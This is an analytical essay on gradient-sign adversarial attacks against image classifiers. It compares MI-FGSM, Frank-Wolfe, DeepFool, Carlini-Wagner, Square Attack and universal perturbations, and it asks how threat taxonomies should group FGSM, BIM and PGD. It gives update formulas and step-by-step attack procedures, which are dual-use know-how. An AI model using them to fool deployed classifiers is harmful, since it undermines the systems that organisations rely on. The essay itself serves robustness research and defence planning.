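*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) describes a less obvious case, an attack on several networks at once. The attack averages the networks' logits, computes the cross-entropy loss from the average, and differentiates that loss with respect to the image. (Averaging the logits worked better than averaging the probabilities or the losses.) However many networks contribute, the attacker gets one gradient with one sign per input value, so BIM's update rule stays the same.

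### Momentum

Dong and colleagues are better known for MI-FGSM, which adds momentum to BIM. It keeps a running total of past gradients, g, and takes the sign of that:

gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α sign(gₜ₊₁)

The decay factor μ sets how much of the old total the attack keeps at each step. The attack divides each new gradient by its L1 norm because gradients vary in size from step to step. This variation doesn't matter in BIM, but in a running total one large gradient could outweigh the others.

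The two-input loss from earlier, L(δ) = δ₁ + 0.4δ₂ − 2δ₁δ₂, shows the difference between BIM and MI-FGSM. With steps of 0.25, both move first to (0.25, 0.25). The gradient there is (0.5, −0.1), so BIM lowers δ₂ next. With μ = 1, MI-FGSM's running total is (1.55, 0.12), so it raises δ₂ again, against the current gradient. MI-FGSM needs eight steps to reach the best corner, compared with six for BIM.

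On this loss, momentum only causes a delay. Dong and colleagues introduced it to steady the direction of the steps and to escape poor local maxima, and their results are strong. They made adversarial examples on each of four ImageNet networks, then tried them on the other three and on three networks defended by ensemble adversarial training. These are the success rates, averaged over the pairs of networks in the last two columns:

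| Attack | Network used to make the examples | Other ordinary networks | Defended networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 55–73% | 28.6% | 10.6% |
| BIM | 99–100% | 24.2% | 7.0% |
| MI-FGSM | 99–100% | 52.4% | 17.0% |

MI-FGSM matches BIM on the source network and transfers more than twice as often.

Under the definition used here, MI-FGSM falls just outside the family. It meets the budget, aim and clipping conditions (Dong and colleagues use steps of ε/K), but it breaks the sign-step condition because the sign it follows can differ from the current gradient's. Setting μ to 0 gives back BIM, and *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) lists FGSM, BIM and MI-FGSM together as the "family of fast gradient sign methods". That grouping is reasonable, but it stretches the definition. BIM's next step depends only on the current input, whereas MI-FGSM's also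 depends on earlier gradients, and no choice of step size, number of steps or starting point can reproduce that dependence.

APGD applies momentum to its update steps rather than to the gradient, so it still takes the sign of the current gradient. It therefore narrowly belongs to the family, though a stricter definition could exclude it.

### The Frank-Wolfe attack

The Frank-Wolfe method, an optimisation algorithm from 1956, stays inside a permitted set without projection. *Conditional Gradient Methods* (Braun, Carderera and colleagues, 2022) describes its basic step as a move towards, but never beyond, an extreme point of the set. The algorithm picks the extreme point that is best for a linear approximation of the objective. For a max-norm box, ignoring the valid range, that point is the corner ε sign(g), which FGSM reaches in a single step.

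Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks*, turned this method into an attack. Without their momentum term, and written for an untargeted attacker, the update is

δₜ₊₁ = (1 − γ)δₜ + γε sign(∇ₓJ(x + δₜ, y))

where γ is between 0 and 1. The attack shrinks the existing perturbation by the fraction γ and then adds a sign step of size γε. No value can exceed (1 − γ)ε + γε = ε, so there is nothing to clip except at the ends of the brightness scale. One step from the clean input with γ = 1 is exactly FGSM.

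The Frank-Wolfe attack differs from BIM after the first step. On the two-input loss with γ = 0.25, it first moves to (0.25, 0.25), as BIM does, and then to (0.44, −0.06). Each later step covers a quarter of the remaining distance to the corner (1, −1). After six steps it is at about (0.82, −0.70), where L is 1.70, while BIM has reached the corner, where L is 2.6. The Frank-Wolfe attack would keep getting closer to the corner without reaching it.

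That reluctance to reach the edge shows up in the experiments by Chen and colleagues. They ran targeted attacks on 250 ImageNet pictures with a budget of 0.05:

| Attack | Success rate | Average gradient steps | Average largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1.2% | 1 | 0.050 |
| PGD | 100% | 8.7 | 0.049 |
| MI-FGSM | 100% | 5.0 | 0.049 |
| Frank-Wolfe with momentum | 100% | 4.8 | 0.019 |

The smaller change is useful to an attacker who wants one, but it is no advantage under a fixed budget that allows both 0.019 and 0.049. Three of the attacks succeeded every time, so we can't tell from this experiment which would find more adversarial examples on a harder network. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, the difference in size was much smaller (0.256 for Frank-Wolfe and 0.277 for PGD).

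Chen and colleagues also prove that their attack converges if the gradient changes smoothly, in the sense that the largest gain the linear approximation predicts for a move within the box shrinks to zero. In the two-input example, this predicted gain is zero at (1, −1), where L is 2.6, but also at (−1, 1), where L is 1.4, so convergence doesn't guarantee that the attack has found the worst case.

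People usually choose Frank-Wolfe because projection can require a lot of computation. Braun and colleagues give examples of sets where finding the nearest permitted point takes far more computation than finding the best extreme point. Frank-Wolfe doesn't have this advantage on a max-norm box, where projection is only clipping.

*Empirical Evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe Methods for Constructing White-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Korotkova and Katrutsa, 2025) compares plain Frank-Wolfe with a momentum version and an "away-step" version, which can also retreat from extreme points that turned out badly. On a CIFAR-10 network with 94.37% clean accuracy, ten steps of each reduced accuracy to 92.08%, 92.13% and 92.10% respectively, while PGD reduced it to 94.19%. Neither addition made the attack stronger in this test, and plain Frank-Wolfe lowered accuracy by about two points more than PGD.

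But these figures are for an L1 budget of 64/255, which limits the total change over all 3,072 values to a quarter of one value's range, so they don't show how Frank-Wolfe compares with PGD in the max-norm box. PGD's poor result is unsurprising, because it spread its changes over 2,957 values on average, which leaves less than 0.0001 for each. Korotkova and Katrutsa report a larger lead for Frank-Wolfe on a vision transformer, but their ten-step accuracies for it are identical to those for the smaller network, which looks like a copying error.

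Frank-Wolfe meets the budget and aim conditions but fails the clipping condition, because it stays inside the box by averaging instead. Whether it meets the sign-step condition is harder to judge. Without momentum, no value ever moves against the sign of the current gradient, but the values move by different amounts. For example, a value at −ε that should rise goes up by 2γε, while one already at +ε stays put. Frank-Wolfe therefore also falls just outside the family, and the published version, which takes the sign of a running average of gradients, is further outside.

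### PGD under other norms

PGD can also run with an L2 or L1 budget, and people still call it PGD. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, set out the three versions side by side. Each takes the steepest step for its own norm, so the L2 version moves along the gradient itself and the L1 version changes only the value with the largest derivative. The projections differ too:

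| Budget | Projection |
|---|---|
| Max norm | clip each value |
| L2 | if the perturbation is too long, scale it down to length ε |
| L1 | if the total is too large, reduce every change by the same amount, stopping at zero, until the total is ε |

For example, projecting the perturbation (0.5, 0.3, −0.05) to fit an L1 budget of 0.6 gives (0.4, 0.2, 0). The first two changes shrink by 0.1 each, and the third becomes zero. Clipping can't do this because it handles each value separately, while the amount to subtract from one value here depends on all the others.

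Changing one value per step is slow, so Maini and colleagues draw a random number k between 5 and 20 and change the k values with the largest derivatives by α/k each. They also skip values already at the end of the brightness scale, since the attack could otherwise keep choosing one that can't change any further.

The L2 and L1 versions have the same aim as ordinary PGD, each within its own budget, but they break the other three conditions. This is a bigger difference than the name suggests. Maini and colleagues trained an MNIST network on each version of PGD and attacked all three networks in several ways under each norm. The table gives the accuracy left when an image counts only if it survives every attack under that norm:

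| Trained on | Max norm, 0.3 | L2, 2.0 | L1, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-norm PGD | 90.3% | 13.6% | 4.2% |
| L2 PGD | 0.4% | 69.2% | 43.4% |
| L1 PGD | 0.0% | 38.5% | 70.0% |

The description "trained against PGD" is true of all three networks. Their budgets differ in size, since a corner of the max-norm box is an L2 distance of 8.4 from the clean digit, and this may explain some of the low figures in the first column. It can't explain why the network trained on max-norm PGD does so badly under the L2 budget, which has a much smaller radius.

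An attack can share a name with the family without belonging to it. Names also vary within the family, since BIM, I-FGSM and "PGD without a random start" are all the same attack.

### Attacks that look for the smallest change

FGSM, BIM and PGD fix a perturbation budget and try to maximize the model's loss within it. Some attacks instead search for the smallest perturbation that causes an error.

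Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, pretend at each step that the classifier is linear, work out the shortest move to its decision boundary, make that move, and repeat until the label changes. The original version measures distance by the L2 norm. For the max norm, each step is

r = (|f| / ‖w‖₁) sign(w)

where f is the difference between a rival class's score and the current class's score, and w is the gradient of that difference. DeepFool picks the rival whose boundary seems closest.

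This step follows the sign of a gradient, but its length depends on the distance to the boundary instead of a fixed budget. Take the linear classifier from earlier, with weights (2, −1, 0.5, −0.5) and a margin of 1. The L1 norm of the weights is 4, so DeepFool changes each input by 1/4 = 0.25, which lands exactly on the boundary. In practice it adds 2% to get across. FGSM with a budget of 0.3 changes each input by 0.3, which is more than it needs to succeed. If the budget is 0.2, FGSM fails, while DeepFool still changes each input by 0.25, which the threat model forbids.

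DeepFool therefore fails the test on budget, aim and clipping. It is a useful warning against defining the family by the sign alone.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool's perturbations for GoogLeNet were about 25 times smaller than FGSM's on average. Their comparison puts FGSM at a disadvantage because they measured size by the L2 norm, while FGSM limits the max norm. They also gave every image the same ε, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them, so most images were changed more than necessary.

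The attack by Carlini and Wagner also keeps changes small, by minimising the size of the perturbation plus a constant c times a loss. Under the max norm, which penalises only the largest change, the optimiser would swing back and forth, reducing one value while another grew past it. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a threshold τ. They start with τ at 1 and cut it by 10% each time all the changes fall below it, until the attack can't shrink the perturbation any further.

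Carlini and Wagner's attack breaks all four conditions. The attacker doesn't fix τ in advance, and exceeding it only incurs a penalty, so τ isn't a true budget. The attack also uses the Adam optimiser instead of sign steps, and stays in the valid range through a change of variables instead of clipping. PGD with Carlini and Wagner's loss meets all four conditions, so "a CW attack" can belong to the family if the writer means only the loss, but not if they mean the whole method.

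FGSM and BIM take a fixed ε, but they can be adapted to find small changes by searching for the smallest ε at which they succeed. Carlini and Wagner did this to compare them with their own attack. For random target classes on CIFAR-10, BIM needed an average change of 0.014 and their attack 0.013, both with a success rate of 100%. FGSM succeeded in only 51% of cases, whatever ε was tried, with an average change of 0.029. When they counted only the easiest target class for each image, BIM needed a smaller average change than their attack (0.0078 against 0.0092).

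Each run in such a search is an ordinary FGSM or BIM attack, but the search itself has no fixed budget. It returns a distance, whereas a single FGSM or BIM attack succeeds or fails at a stated ε. It makes most sense to count the runs as members of the family and the search as a way of using them.

### Attacks without the gradient

Square Attack keeps the box and drops the gradient. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, designed it for an attacker who can see the network's scores for each class but not its weights. It works as follows:

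1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, with each colour channel of each stripe shifted by +ε or −ε at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position, and add +2ε or −2ε to each colour channel in it.
3. Clip to the budget and the valid range.
4. Keep the new image if it lowers the true class's lead over its closest rival, and otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat, with smaller squares as the attack goes on.

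When a value at either limit is shifted by 2ε and then clipped, it either stays where it was or moves to the opposite limit, so the attack always stays at a corner of the permitted box. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose this design because successful max-norm perturbations usually have nearly every value at a limit.

Sharing a threat model with PGD is not enough to make an attack a member of the family. Square Attack meets the budget, aim and clipping conditions but clearly breaks the sign-step condition. It is designed for an attacker who knows less, but a white-box attacker can run it too, and AutoAttack includes it for that purpose. The goal, the knowledge and the box are then the same as for PGD, but the search is completely different. The exact solver that Tjeng and colleagues used also searches the same box, and it is not a gradient-sign attack either.

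Whether an attack uses gradients can change how robust a network appears. Maini and colleagues trained a network on max-norm PGD, then attacked it with an L2 budget of 2.0. Its accuracy was 68.8% under L2 PGD but 18.2% under the Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted class and no gradients. Something misled the gradient-based search but did not affect the Boundary Attack.

A harder case is an attacker who can't compute the gradient but estimates it. The attacker queries the network at two points, slightly ahead of the current image and slightly behind it along a random direction, and uses the difference in loss to estimate the slope in that direction. Averaging over many directions gives an approximate gradient that PGD can use. Chen and colleagues tested such an attack, NES-PGD, on ImageNet with the same budget of 0.05 as white-box PGD. It succeeded on 88% of images with an average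 of 26,303 queries, whereas white-box PGD succeeded on all of them with an average of 8.7 gradients.

NES-PGD is better treated as PGD adapted to a different threat model than as a member of the family. The family's shared threat model assumes that the attacker has the gradient, but an attacker using NES-PGD has to estimate it, and most of the work goes into that estimate. With a perfect estimate, NES-PGD would take the same steps as PGD, so someone who cares only about the search could include it.

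### One perturbation for many inputs

A universal perturbation is a single δ that makes the network change its answer on most images. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) builds one by going through a set of images. Whenever the current δ fails to change the network's answer on an image, the method uses DeepFool to find the smallest addition that does, adds it to δ, and projects the result back onto the budget. It repeats this until δ works on enough of the images.

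"Universal Adversarial Perturbations" presents an attack that seeks a single perturbation to change a network's answers on most images. With a max-norm budget of 10 on the 255 scale and 10,000 images to learn from, these perturbations changed the answers of six ImageNet networks on 78% to 94% of new images, counting changes from one wrong answer to another. The attack has a fixed budget and a projection, but it is outside the family because it takes minimum-change steps and aims for one perturbation that works across images.

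PGD can make universal perturbations too. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) replaces the loss for one image with the average loss over many. *Universal Adversarial Training* (2018) also makes them with stochastic gradient methods, which sample images at each step, and reports that these are much faster than earlier methods.

Universal PGD is outside the family only because the aim condition is worded to require one given input. If the average loss across images counted as just another loss, PGD on it would pass the whole test. The condition requires one input because attacking many images with a shared pattern is a different problem. Suppose the loss gradient for one pixel value is +3 on one image and −1 on another. The average is +1, so a shared sign step raises that value by ε on both. The linear approximation predicts that the loss will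 rise by 3ε on the first image and fall by ε on the second, whereas separate FGSM attacks would raise the loss on both. The universal attacker accepts a weaker attack on some images in exchange for a pattern that they can prepare before seeing the image.

### Verdicts

"Judgement" marks the cases where a reasonable reader could decide the other way.

| Attack | Budget | Aim | Sign step | Clipping | Verdict |
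|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, BIM, max-norm PGD | yes | yes | yes | yes | inside |
| The same with another loss or a target class | yes | yes | yes | yes | inside |
| APGD | yes | yes | yes, blended with the last move | yes | inside (judgement) |
| MI-FGSM | yes | yes | no, running total | yes, or not needed | outside (judgement) |
| Frank-Wolfe without momentum | yes | yes | partly, unequal moves | no, averaging | outside (judgement) |
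| Max-norm PGD with raw gradients | yes | yes | no | yes | outside |
| PGD under L2 or L1 | no | yes, in its own budget | no | no, other projection | outside |
| DeepFool, max-norm version | no | no | yes | no | outside |
| Carlini and Wagner's max-norm attack | no | no | no | no | outside |
| Search for the smallest ε at which BIM succeeds | no | no | yes, in each run | yes, in each run | outside (judgement) |
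| NES-PGD | yes | yes | estimated gradient | yes | outside (judgement) |
| Square Attack | yes | yes | no | yes | outside |
| Universal perturbation from DeepFool steps | yes | no | no | yes | outside |
| Universal perturbation from PGD | yes | no, average over inputs | yes | yes | outside (judgement) |

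## Whether a taxonomy of attacks should list the three as one

FGSM, BIM and PGD pass the same four-part test, but that alone doesn't mean a taxonomy should list them as one attack. The grouping depends on what the taxonomy is for, and a list of threats to a company's systems may need different entries from a ranking of algorithms.

### The argument for a single entry

The case for merging the three has four premises:

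1. Attacks belong in one entry if they share the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted actions and work by the same mechanism, unless some remaining difference warrants separate entries.
2. FGSM, BIM and PGD share all of these.
3. The remaining differences are the number of steps, the step size, the starting point and the number of restarts.
4. Differences of this kind don't warrant separate entries.

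Therefore FGSM, BIM and PGD belong in one entry.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. The "unless" clause keeps the argument fair, because without it a shared threat model and mechanism would be enough to list the three attacks as one, and PGD's greater strength would be irrelevant by definition.

FGSM, BIM and PGD share a threat model and a mechanism only when PGD uses a max-norm budget. An L2 budget permits a different set of changes, and PGD takes different steps under it, so an entry that merges the three attacks has to name the norm.

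Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples*, a survey of attacks and defences, would reject the claim that the three share a threat model, even for the max norm. They divide the threat model into four aspects, including "attack frequency", which separates one-time attacks from iterative ones. By that definition, FGSM and BIM have different threat models. They make the distinction because an attacker who needs an adversarial example in real time should choose a one-time attack, which may also be the only feasible kind for some computationally heavy tasks.

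A deadline limits an attacker, so it belongs in a threat model. But it sets a maximum number of steps, which needn't be one. If computing a gradient takes 5 milliseconds and a video frame lasts 40, the attacker has time for eight steps per frame. The threat model should include the deadline and leave the number of steps to the attacker, as with computing power in general.

### What published taxonomies do

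*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life cycle at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It doesn't classify them by algorithm. Its index has one code for evasion (NISTAML.022), which means altering inputs to fool a trained model, and another for black-box evasion (NISTAML.025), but none for individual algorithms. White-box FGSM, BIM and PGD therefore all come under evasion, along with DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack.

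The running text of the same document groups them differently. It describes FGSM and its iterative extension, BIM, together in one paragraph, then lists PGD among notable later attacks, next to DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's. Vassilev and colleagues describe the attacks in that list as aiming to make perturbations smaller and to support several distance measures. PGD works with several norms, but it looks for a damaging perturbation within the budget, not a small one. The list also separates PGD from BIM, the attack most similar to it, and groups it with two attacks that fail the membership test. This grouping is probably a result of telling the history in order, since the classification doesn't depend on it.

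ATLAS, a knowledge base of techniques for attacking AI systems maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, has an entry called *Craft Adversarial Data* that divides methods by the attacker's knowledge of the model and access to it. Under *White-Box Optimization*, the attacker has full access to the target and optimises the adversarial example directly. The definition names no algorithm, so it covers all three attacks and many others. *Black-Box Optimization* is for an attacker who can only query the model. Under *Black-Box Transfer*, the attacker runs white-box optimisation on a stand-in model and uses the result against the real one. Running the same PGD code on the target and then on a stand-in therefore counts as two techniques in ATLAS. Because ATLAS is meant to trace what an attacker does, the entries also link to other steps in an attack, such as checking that the example works and using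 it to evade the model.

Surveys of the research literature split the attacks up more. In the main table of Yuan and colleagues, FGSM is a one-time attack and BIM an iterative one, while PGD, then very new, doesn't appear. Their table also has some odd placements:

- It gives FGSM and BIM no limit on the perturbation, although the survey prints BIM's clipping formula, which enforces one.
- It lists MI-FGSM, which is BIM with momentum, as having a limit.
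- Its iterative row includes the paper from which the survey takes a one-step, targeted version of FGSM.

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives separate rows to FGSM, BIM, BIM aimed at the least likely class, FGSM with a random start, and MI-FGSM. The least-likely-class row looks redundant, because the BIM row already covers targeted attacks. PGD has no row among the attacks and appears only as part of a defence, under "PGD adversarial training".

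Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, come closest to listing exactly these three as one entry. They describe FGSM and its iterative variants, BIM and PGD, as the first generation of attacks that alter pixels. But their side-by-side list of update formulas shows FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM as three methods and leaves out BIM.

*AttackBench* lists FGSM, BIM and PGD in separate rows but assigns them all to one type, "FixedBudget", which it distinguishes from the type for attacks that search for the smallest perturbation. "FixedBudget" is broader than the gradient-sign family, since it also includes APGD and a version of PGD that limits how many pixels change.

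| Taxonomy | What it is for | Where the three go |
|---|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues, index | a common language for standards and security guidance | one entry, with other white-box evasion attacks |
| MITRE ATLAS | tracing what attackers do | one entry, with other white-box optimisation |
| Yuan and colleagues | an overview of methods | FGSM and BIM apart, PGD absent |
| Wiyatno and colleagues | explaining how each method works | FGSM and BIM apart, PGD among the defences |
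| Guo and colleagues | tracing how attacks developed | one generation, but separate methods |
| *AttackBench* | ranking attacks fairly | three entries of one type |

None of these taxonomies has an entry for exactly FGSM, BIM and PGD. The two that people use to protect systems have broader entries, and those written for researchers have narrower ones. The proposed merger would therefore be new, though that isn't an argument against it.

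### The right grouping depends on the purpose

The pattern in the table counts against the rule that attacks with the same threat model and mechanism belong together. Other rules are just as coherent. A historian could list attacks by date. Someone planning computing resources could group them by how much computation they need, which would put FGSM with other one-gradient methods and PGD with Carlini and Wagner's attack. Someone interested in fooling unfamiliar networks might group FGSM with MI-FGSM, because both transfer better than BIM.

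For a taxonomy that helps people defend models, the rule is better justified than these alternatives. The threat model specifies what a defence has to withstand, and the mechanism suggests which defences could stop the attack and which might only appear to. For example, a network that hides its gradients may resist FGSM, BIM and PGD but still be vulnerable to Square Attack. The premise is reasonable for taxonomies meant for defenders, but it isn't true of taxonomies in general.

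Even defenders may want a coarser rule. Hyrum Anderson of Cisco, a co-author of the NIST taxonomy, says that taxonomies organise our understanding of attacks and make communication easier in a fast-moving field. The 2025 edition added its index partly so that other documents could refer to its entries. An index with a code for each algorithm would need constant additions, making it less useful as a shared reference. Vassilev and colleagues mention more than 11,354 references on adversarial machine learning between 2021 and July 2024. NIST and MITRE keep their lists short by leaving out the mechanism almost entirely.

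### What a merged entry could hide

The premise that differences in settings don't warrant separate entries faces a more practical objection. Suppose a company buys an image classifier whose data sheet promises 87% accuracy "under gradient-sign attacks". That figure could be correct for FGSM, but some networks that resist FGSM fail on practically every image under PGD. If the taxonomy has one entry for all three attacks, the supplier can fill it in truthfully without telling the buyer whether the classifier resists PGD.

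Separate entries would make the omission easier to notice, since the PGD row would be empty. But separate names didn't prevent the mistake, even though FGSM and BIM have had them since 2016 and PGD since 2017. Wiyatno and colleagues describe how researchers who trained networks on FGSM examples became complacent, wrongly believing the networks would resist unseen attacks. Vassilev and colleagues write that the field has a history of testing defences against relatively weak adversaries, only for stronger attacks to break them.

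A filled-in row for PGD might not reassure a careful buyer either. If a tester runs PGD for three steps of ε/10, each value can move at most 0.3ε from its random starting point. Pan's collapsed network looked robust under three-step PGD but not under ten-step PGD.

*AttackBench* tests on a larger scale how much can be inferred from these names. It runs each library's version of an attack with the library's default settings, up to a limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. For attacks that need a fixed budget ε, it searches for the smallest one that works, doubling ε after a failure and halving it after a success until it has an interval to narrow down. It then scores each attack against the best result any tested attack achieved on each image. A score of 100 means the attack matched the best result on every image.

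These scores are for two defended CIFAR-10 networks, one adversarially trained to generalise to unseen attacks and the other the k-winners-take-all network. AdvLib and DeepRobust are two more attack libraries.

| Attack and library | Adversarially trained network | k-winners-take-all |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, five libraries | 62.1 | 51.8 |
| BIM, Foolbox | 98.3 | 83.5 |
| PGD, AdvLib | 97.3 | 81.9 |
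| PGD, Foolbox | 96.5 | 76.0 |
| PGD, DeepRobust | 85.4 | 81.7 |
| PGD, Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | 85.3 | 86.6 |
| PGD, Torchattacks | 85.1 | 80.9 |

All five versions of FGSM score the same on each network, as expected, because with the usual loss and labels FGSM has no settings except the budget, so its name describes it almost completely. The PGD scores span 12 points on one network and 11 on the other. The libraries' ranking also changes between networks, with Foolbox's PGD scoring 11 points higher than the Toolbox's on the first and 11 points lower on the second. BIM scores a point above the best PGD on one network and in the middle of the PGD scores on the other. Default settings probably account for much of this spread, though the benchmark doesn't isolate them.

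FGSM therefore behaves differently from BIM and PGD here, and a taxonomy that ignores this loses information. But the label "BIM" or "PGD" is less informative than the attack's settings. If a taxonomy has to split the family by name alone, these scores support dividing it into one-step and multi-step attacks, as Yuan and colleagues do, rather than into three.

Even the division between single-step and multi-step attacks is not sharp. PGD with 100 steps can be stronger than PGD with 40, yet nobody proposes listing them separately. Training on two-step PGD can cause the same collapse in robustness as training on FGSM, though only at larger perturbation budgets. More steps also don't always make an attack more effective, because FGSM examples can transfer between models and survive printing better than BIM examples.

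The best reply to the objection is to merge the entries but require anyone who reports a result to state the norm and budget, the loss and labels, the number and size of the steps, the starting point, the number of restarts and the version of the code. The data sheet would then read "87%, max norm, 8/255, one step of 8/255 from the clean image", and a specialist would see the problem at once.

The entry should also warn that a one-step result alone is not evidence of robustness, since a buyer who isn't a specialist might not realize this. A single entry for the three attacks is defensible if it includes both the settings and this warning. Otherwise the objection to merging them holds, because the entry omits details readers need to judge whether a robustness figure is meaningful.

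### Does the argument prove too much?

A critic can also accept every premise and ask which attacks would remain separate, since any difference between attacks becomes a setting if the procedure is written to include it. If the common procedure includes a decay factor μ, then FGSM, BIM and PGD all have μ = 0, while MI-FGSM has μ = 1. If it also includes a rule for changing the step size, APGD is another choice of settings.

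Guo and colleagues describe theoretical work that goes further and treats many different attacks as gradient descent with different rules for adapting the steps. Their classification by underlying mechanism has only two groups: methods that optimise an image using gradients, and methods that train a generative model to produce adversarial examples. Under this classification, FGSM has the same mechanism as Carlini and Wagner's attack, so the argument for merging the three attacks leads to an entry about as broad as MITRE's.

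Some of this expansion is easy to prevent. The combined entry can exclude L2 PGD because it has a different threat model, and DeepFool because it has a different objective.

Momentum is harder to exclude, because MI-FGSM has the same goal, knowledge and budget as BIM. A rule that an entry may include only attacks that differ in settings its members already have would exclude MI-FGSM, which adds a memory of past gradients. But the same rule would have kept PGD out of an entry for FGSM and BIM when it appeared in 2017, because PGD added a random start, while FGSM and BIM, as first defined, started from the clean image.

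Still, a random start changes only where the search begins, whereas momentum changes the rule for each step, so that an attack can move a pixel against the current gradient. The sign-step condition in the membership test uses this difference to decide which attacks belong to the family. That is reasonable, but other criteria would be too, as the test's judgement calls on APGD and MI-FGSM showed.

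A taxonomy could also accept the expansion and list MI-FGSM with BIM. That is fine for a list of threats, because in both attacks the attacker has the weights and follows gradients. It is a serious problem for a study of transfer, since MI-FGSM transferred more than twice as often as BIM in Dong and colleagues' tests, and a merged entry would have no place for that comparison. The critic is therefore right that "same mechanism" doesn't fix the boundary of the entry. A taxonomy that merges the three has to state its membership conditions rather than rely on readers to infer them from the word "family".

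### A security team listing threats

A security team lists threats to decide what to protect and how. At a bank whose software reads handwritten cheques, the team would describe FGSM, BIM and PGD in nearly the same way. In all three, the attacker needs the model's weights and a way to submit an altered image file, and succeeds if the software misreads the amount.

The countermeasures are the same too. Vassilev and colleagues list three promising kinds for evasion as a whole:

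- adversarial training
- randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the input and returns the most likely answer
- formal verification, which tries to prove that no permitted change causes an error

Listing the three separately could distort the team's priorities by counting one attacker three times. Suppose the team scores each entry from 1 to 5 for risk and adds up the scores in each category. If FGSM, BIM and PGD get 3 each, they contribute 9 points to evasion, while tampering with the training data, as a single entry, can't contribute more than 5 to its category.

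Separate entries would also give a lot of space to methods that real attackers may not use. Vassilev and colleagues report a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without using optimisation. ATLAS has a category for this kind of attack, manual modification. A team's list with three rows for gradient-sign attacks and none for cropping would be badly out of proportion.

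A single entry for FGSM, BIM and PGD serves this team best, though MITRE's broader entry may work just as well. Listing the three as separate entries under a parent does no harm as long as the team scores only the parent, but the separate entries wouldn't change any decision.

When the team knows the algorithm and its settings, it can still record them in the incident report without lengthening the list of threats. ATLAS follows the model of ATT&CK, MITRE's older knowledge base of conventional cyberattacks. MITRE (2020) described ATT&CK's design partly to guide people building similar knowledge bases for new fields. Infosec Institute's *MITRE ATT&CK framework techniques, sub-techniques & procedures* explains that a technique can have sub-techniques, which are ways of carrying it out, and procedures, which are known cases of its use. For example, trying common passwords on many accounts is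 a sub-technique of brute-force guessing. By analogy, white-box optimisation is a sub-technique of crafting adversarial data, and an incident in which somebody ran 40 steps of PGD would be a procedure.

### A researcher reporting a defence

A researcher has to report both a claim about a threat model, such as white-box attacks within a max-norm budget of 8/255, and the evidence for it, which consists of particular runs of particular attacks.

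Suppose the network correctly classifies 850 of 1,000 test images under FGSM, 480 under BIM and 450 under PGD, with 440 classified correctly under all three. The robustness claim should include only the 44%, as an upper bound on robust accuracy. If the taxonomy lists the attacks separately, the paper appears to report three kinds of robustness, and a reader might be impressed by the 85% or average the three results to get 59%. But if the taxonomy combines them into one entry without settings, the researcher could report the 85% alone.

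A merged entry that requires each run's settings suits this researcher best. The paper would give 44% as the headline result and list each run and its settings below. The list could include runs that don't fit the three names, such as FGSM from a random start, as well as two runs of PGD with different step sizes. A parent entry with three child entries works nearly as well if the paper reports the 44% under the parent, but the researcher would have to put those extra runs under one of the three names.

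A merged entry can't make a weak set of attacks strong. A researcher could fill it in correctly with ten runs of FGSM-like attacks and still show very little about a model's robustness. But the entry would make clear that all the evidence comes from one kind of search, which is a reason to add attacks from outside the family.

### A benchmark builder

Somebody who ranks attacks needs to list FGSM, BIM and PGD separately, though the other two users can merge them. On the adversarially trained network in the table of scores, the eleven implementations of the three attacks average 78, but none scored within seven points of that. The best score, 98.3, would be no better as a summary, because it doesn't reflect FGSM's one advantage, its speed. In Foolbox, FGSM needed 60 passes through this network per image and took 17 seconds in total, while BIM needed 1,990 passes and took 211 seconds.

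Three unconnected entries would preserve these differences but hide how the attacks are related. A user who saw BIM and PGD near the top of the ranking might take them as independent evidence that a network is weak, even though the two run almost the same search. A parent entry with three child entries shows the relationship and keeps the scores separate, so it serves the benchmark builder best.

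Each child entry needs a further level for implementations and settings. *AttackBench* tests 102 implementations of about 20 attacks, and some of its largest gaps are between versions of the same attack. On ImageNet under the max norm, APGD scored 97 in AdvLib and 39.1 in its original code. By default, AdvLib uses the DLR loss and the original uses cross-entropy. Under an L1 limit on CIFAR-10, APGD scored 91 in the original code and 26 in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which uses five random starts by default where the original uses one. Extra starts usually make an attack stronger, but here they lowered the score by using up the permitted passes before the search could try smaller budgets.

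### If one taxonomy has to serve all three

| User | One merged entry | Three entries | Parent with three children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security team | best | counts one threat three times | usable, but the children add nothing |
| Researcher reporting a defence | best if it requires the settings, misleading if not | suggests three kinds of robustness | good if the parent carries the worst case |
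| Benchmark builder | loses the comparison | keeps the scores but hides the relationship | best, with implementations below |

Anyone may use a public taxonomy, and a parent entry with three child entries is the only arrangement in the table that works for all users. It adds very little work for the security team, which can stop reading at the parent. The parent would state the threat model and the conditions for membership, and each child would require the settings of every run to be reported. FGSM, BIM and PGD would then be names for common choices of settings, and a new combination wouldn't need its own entry.
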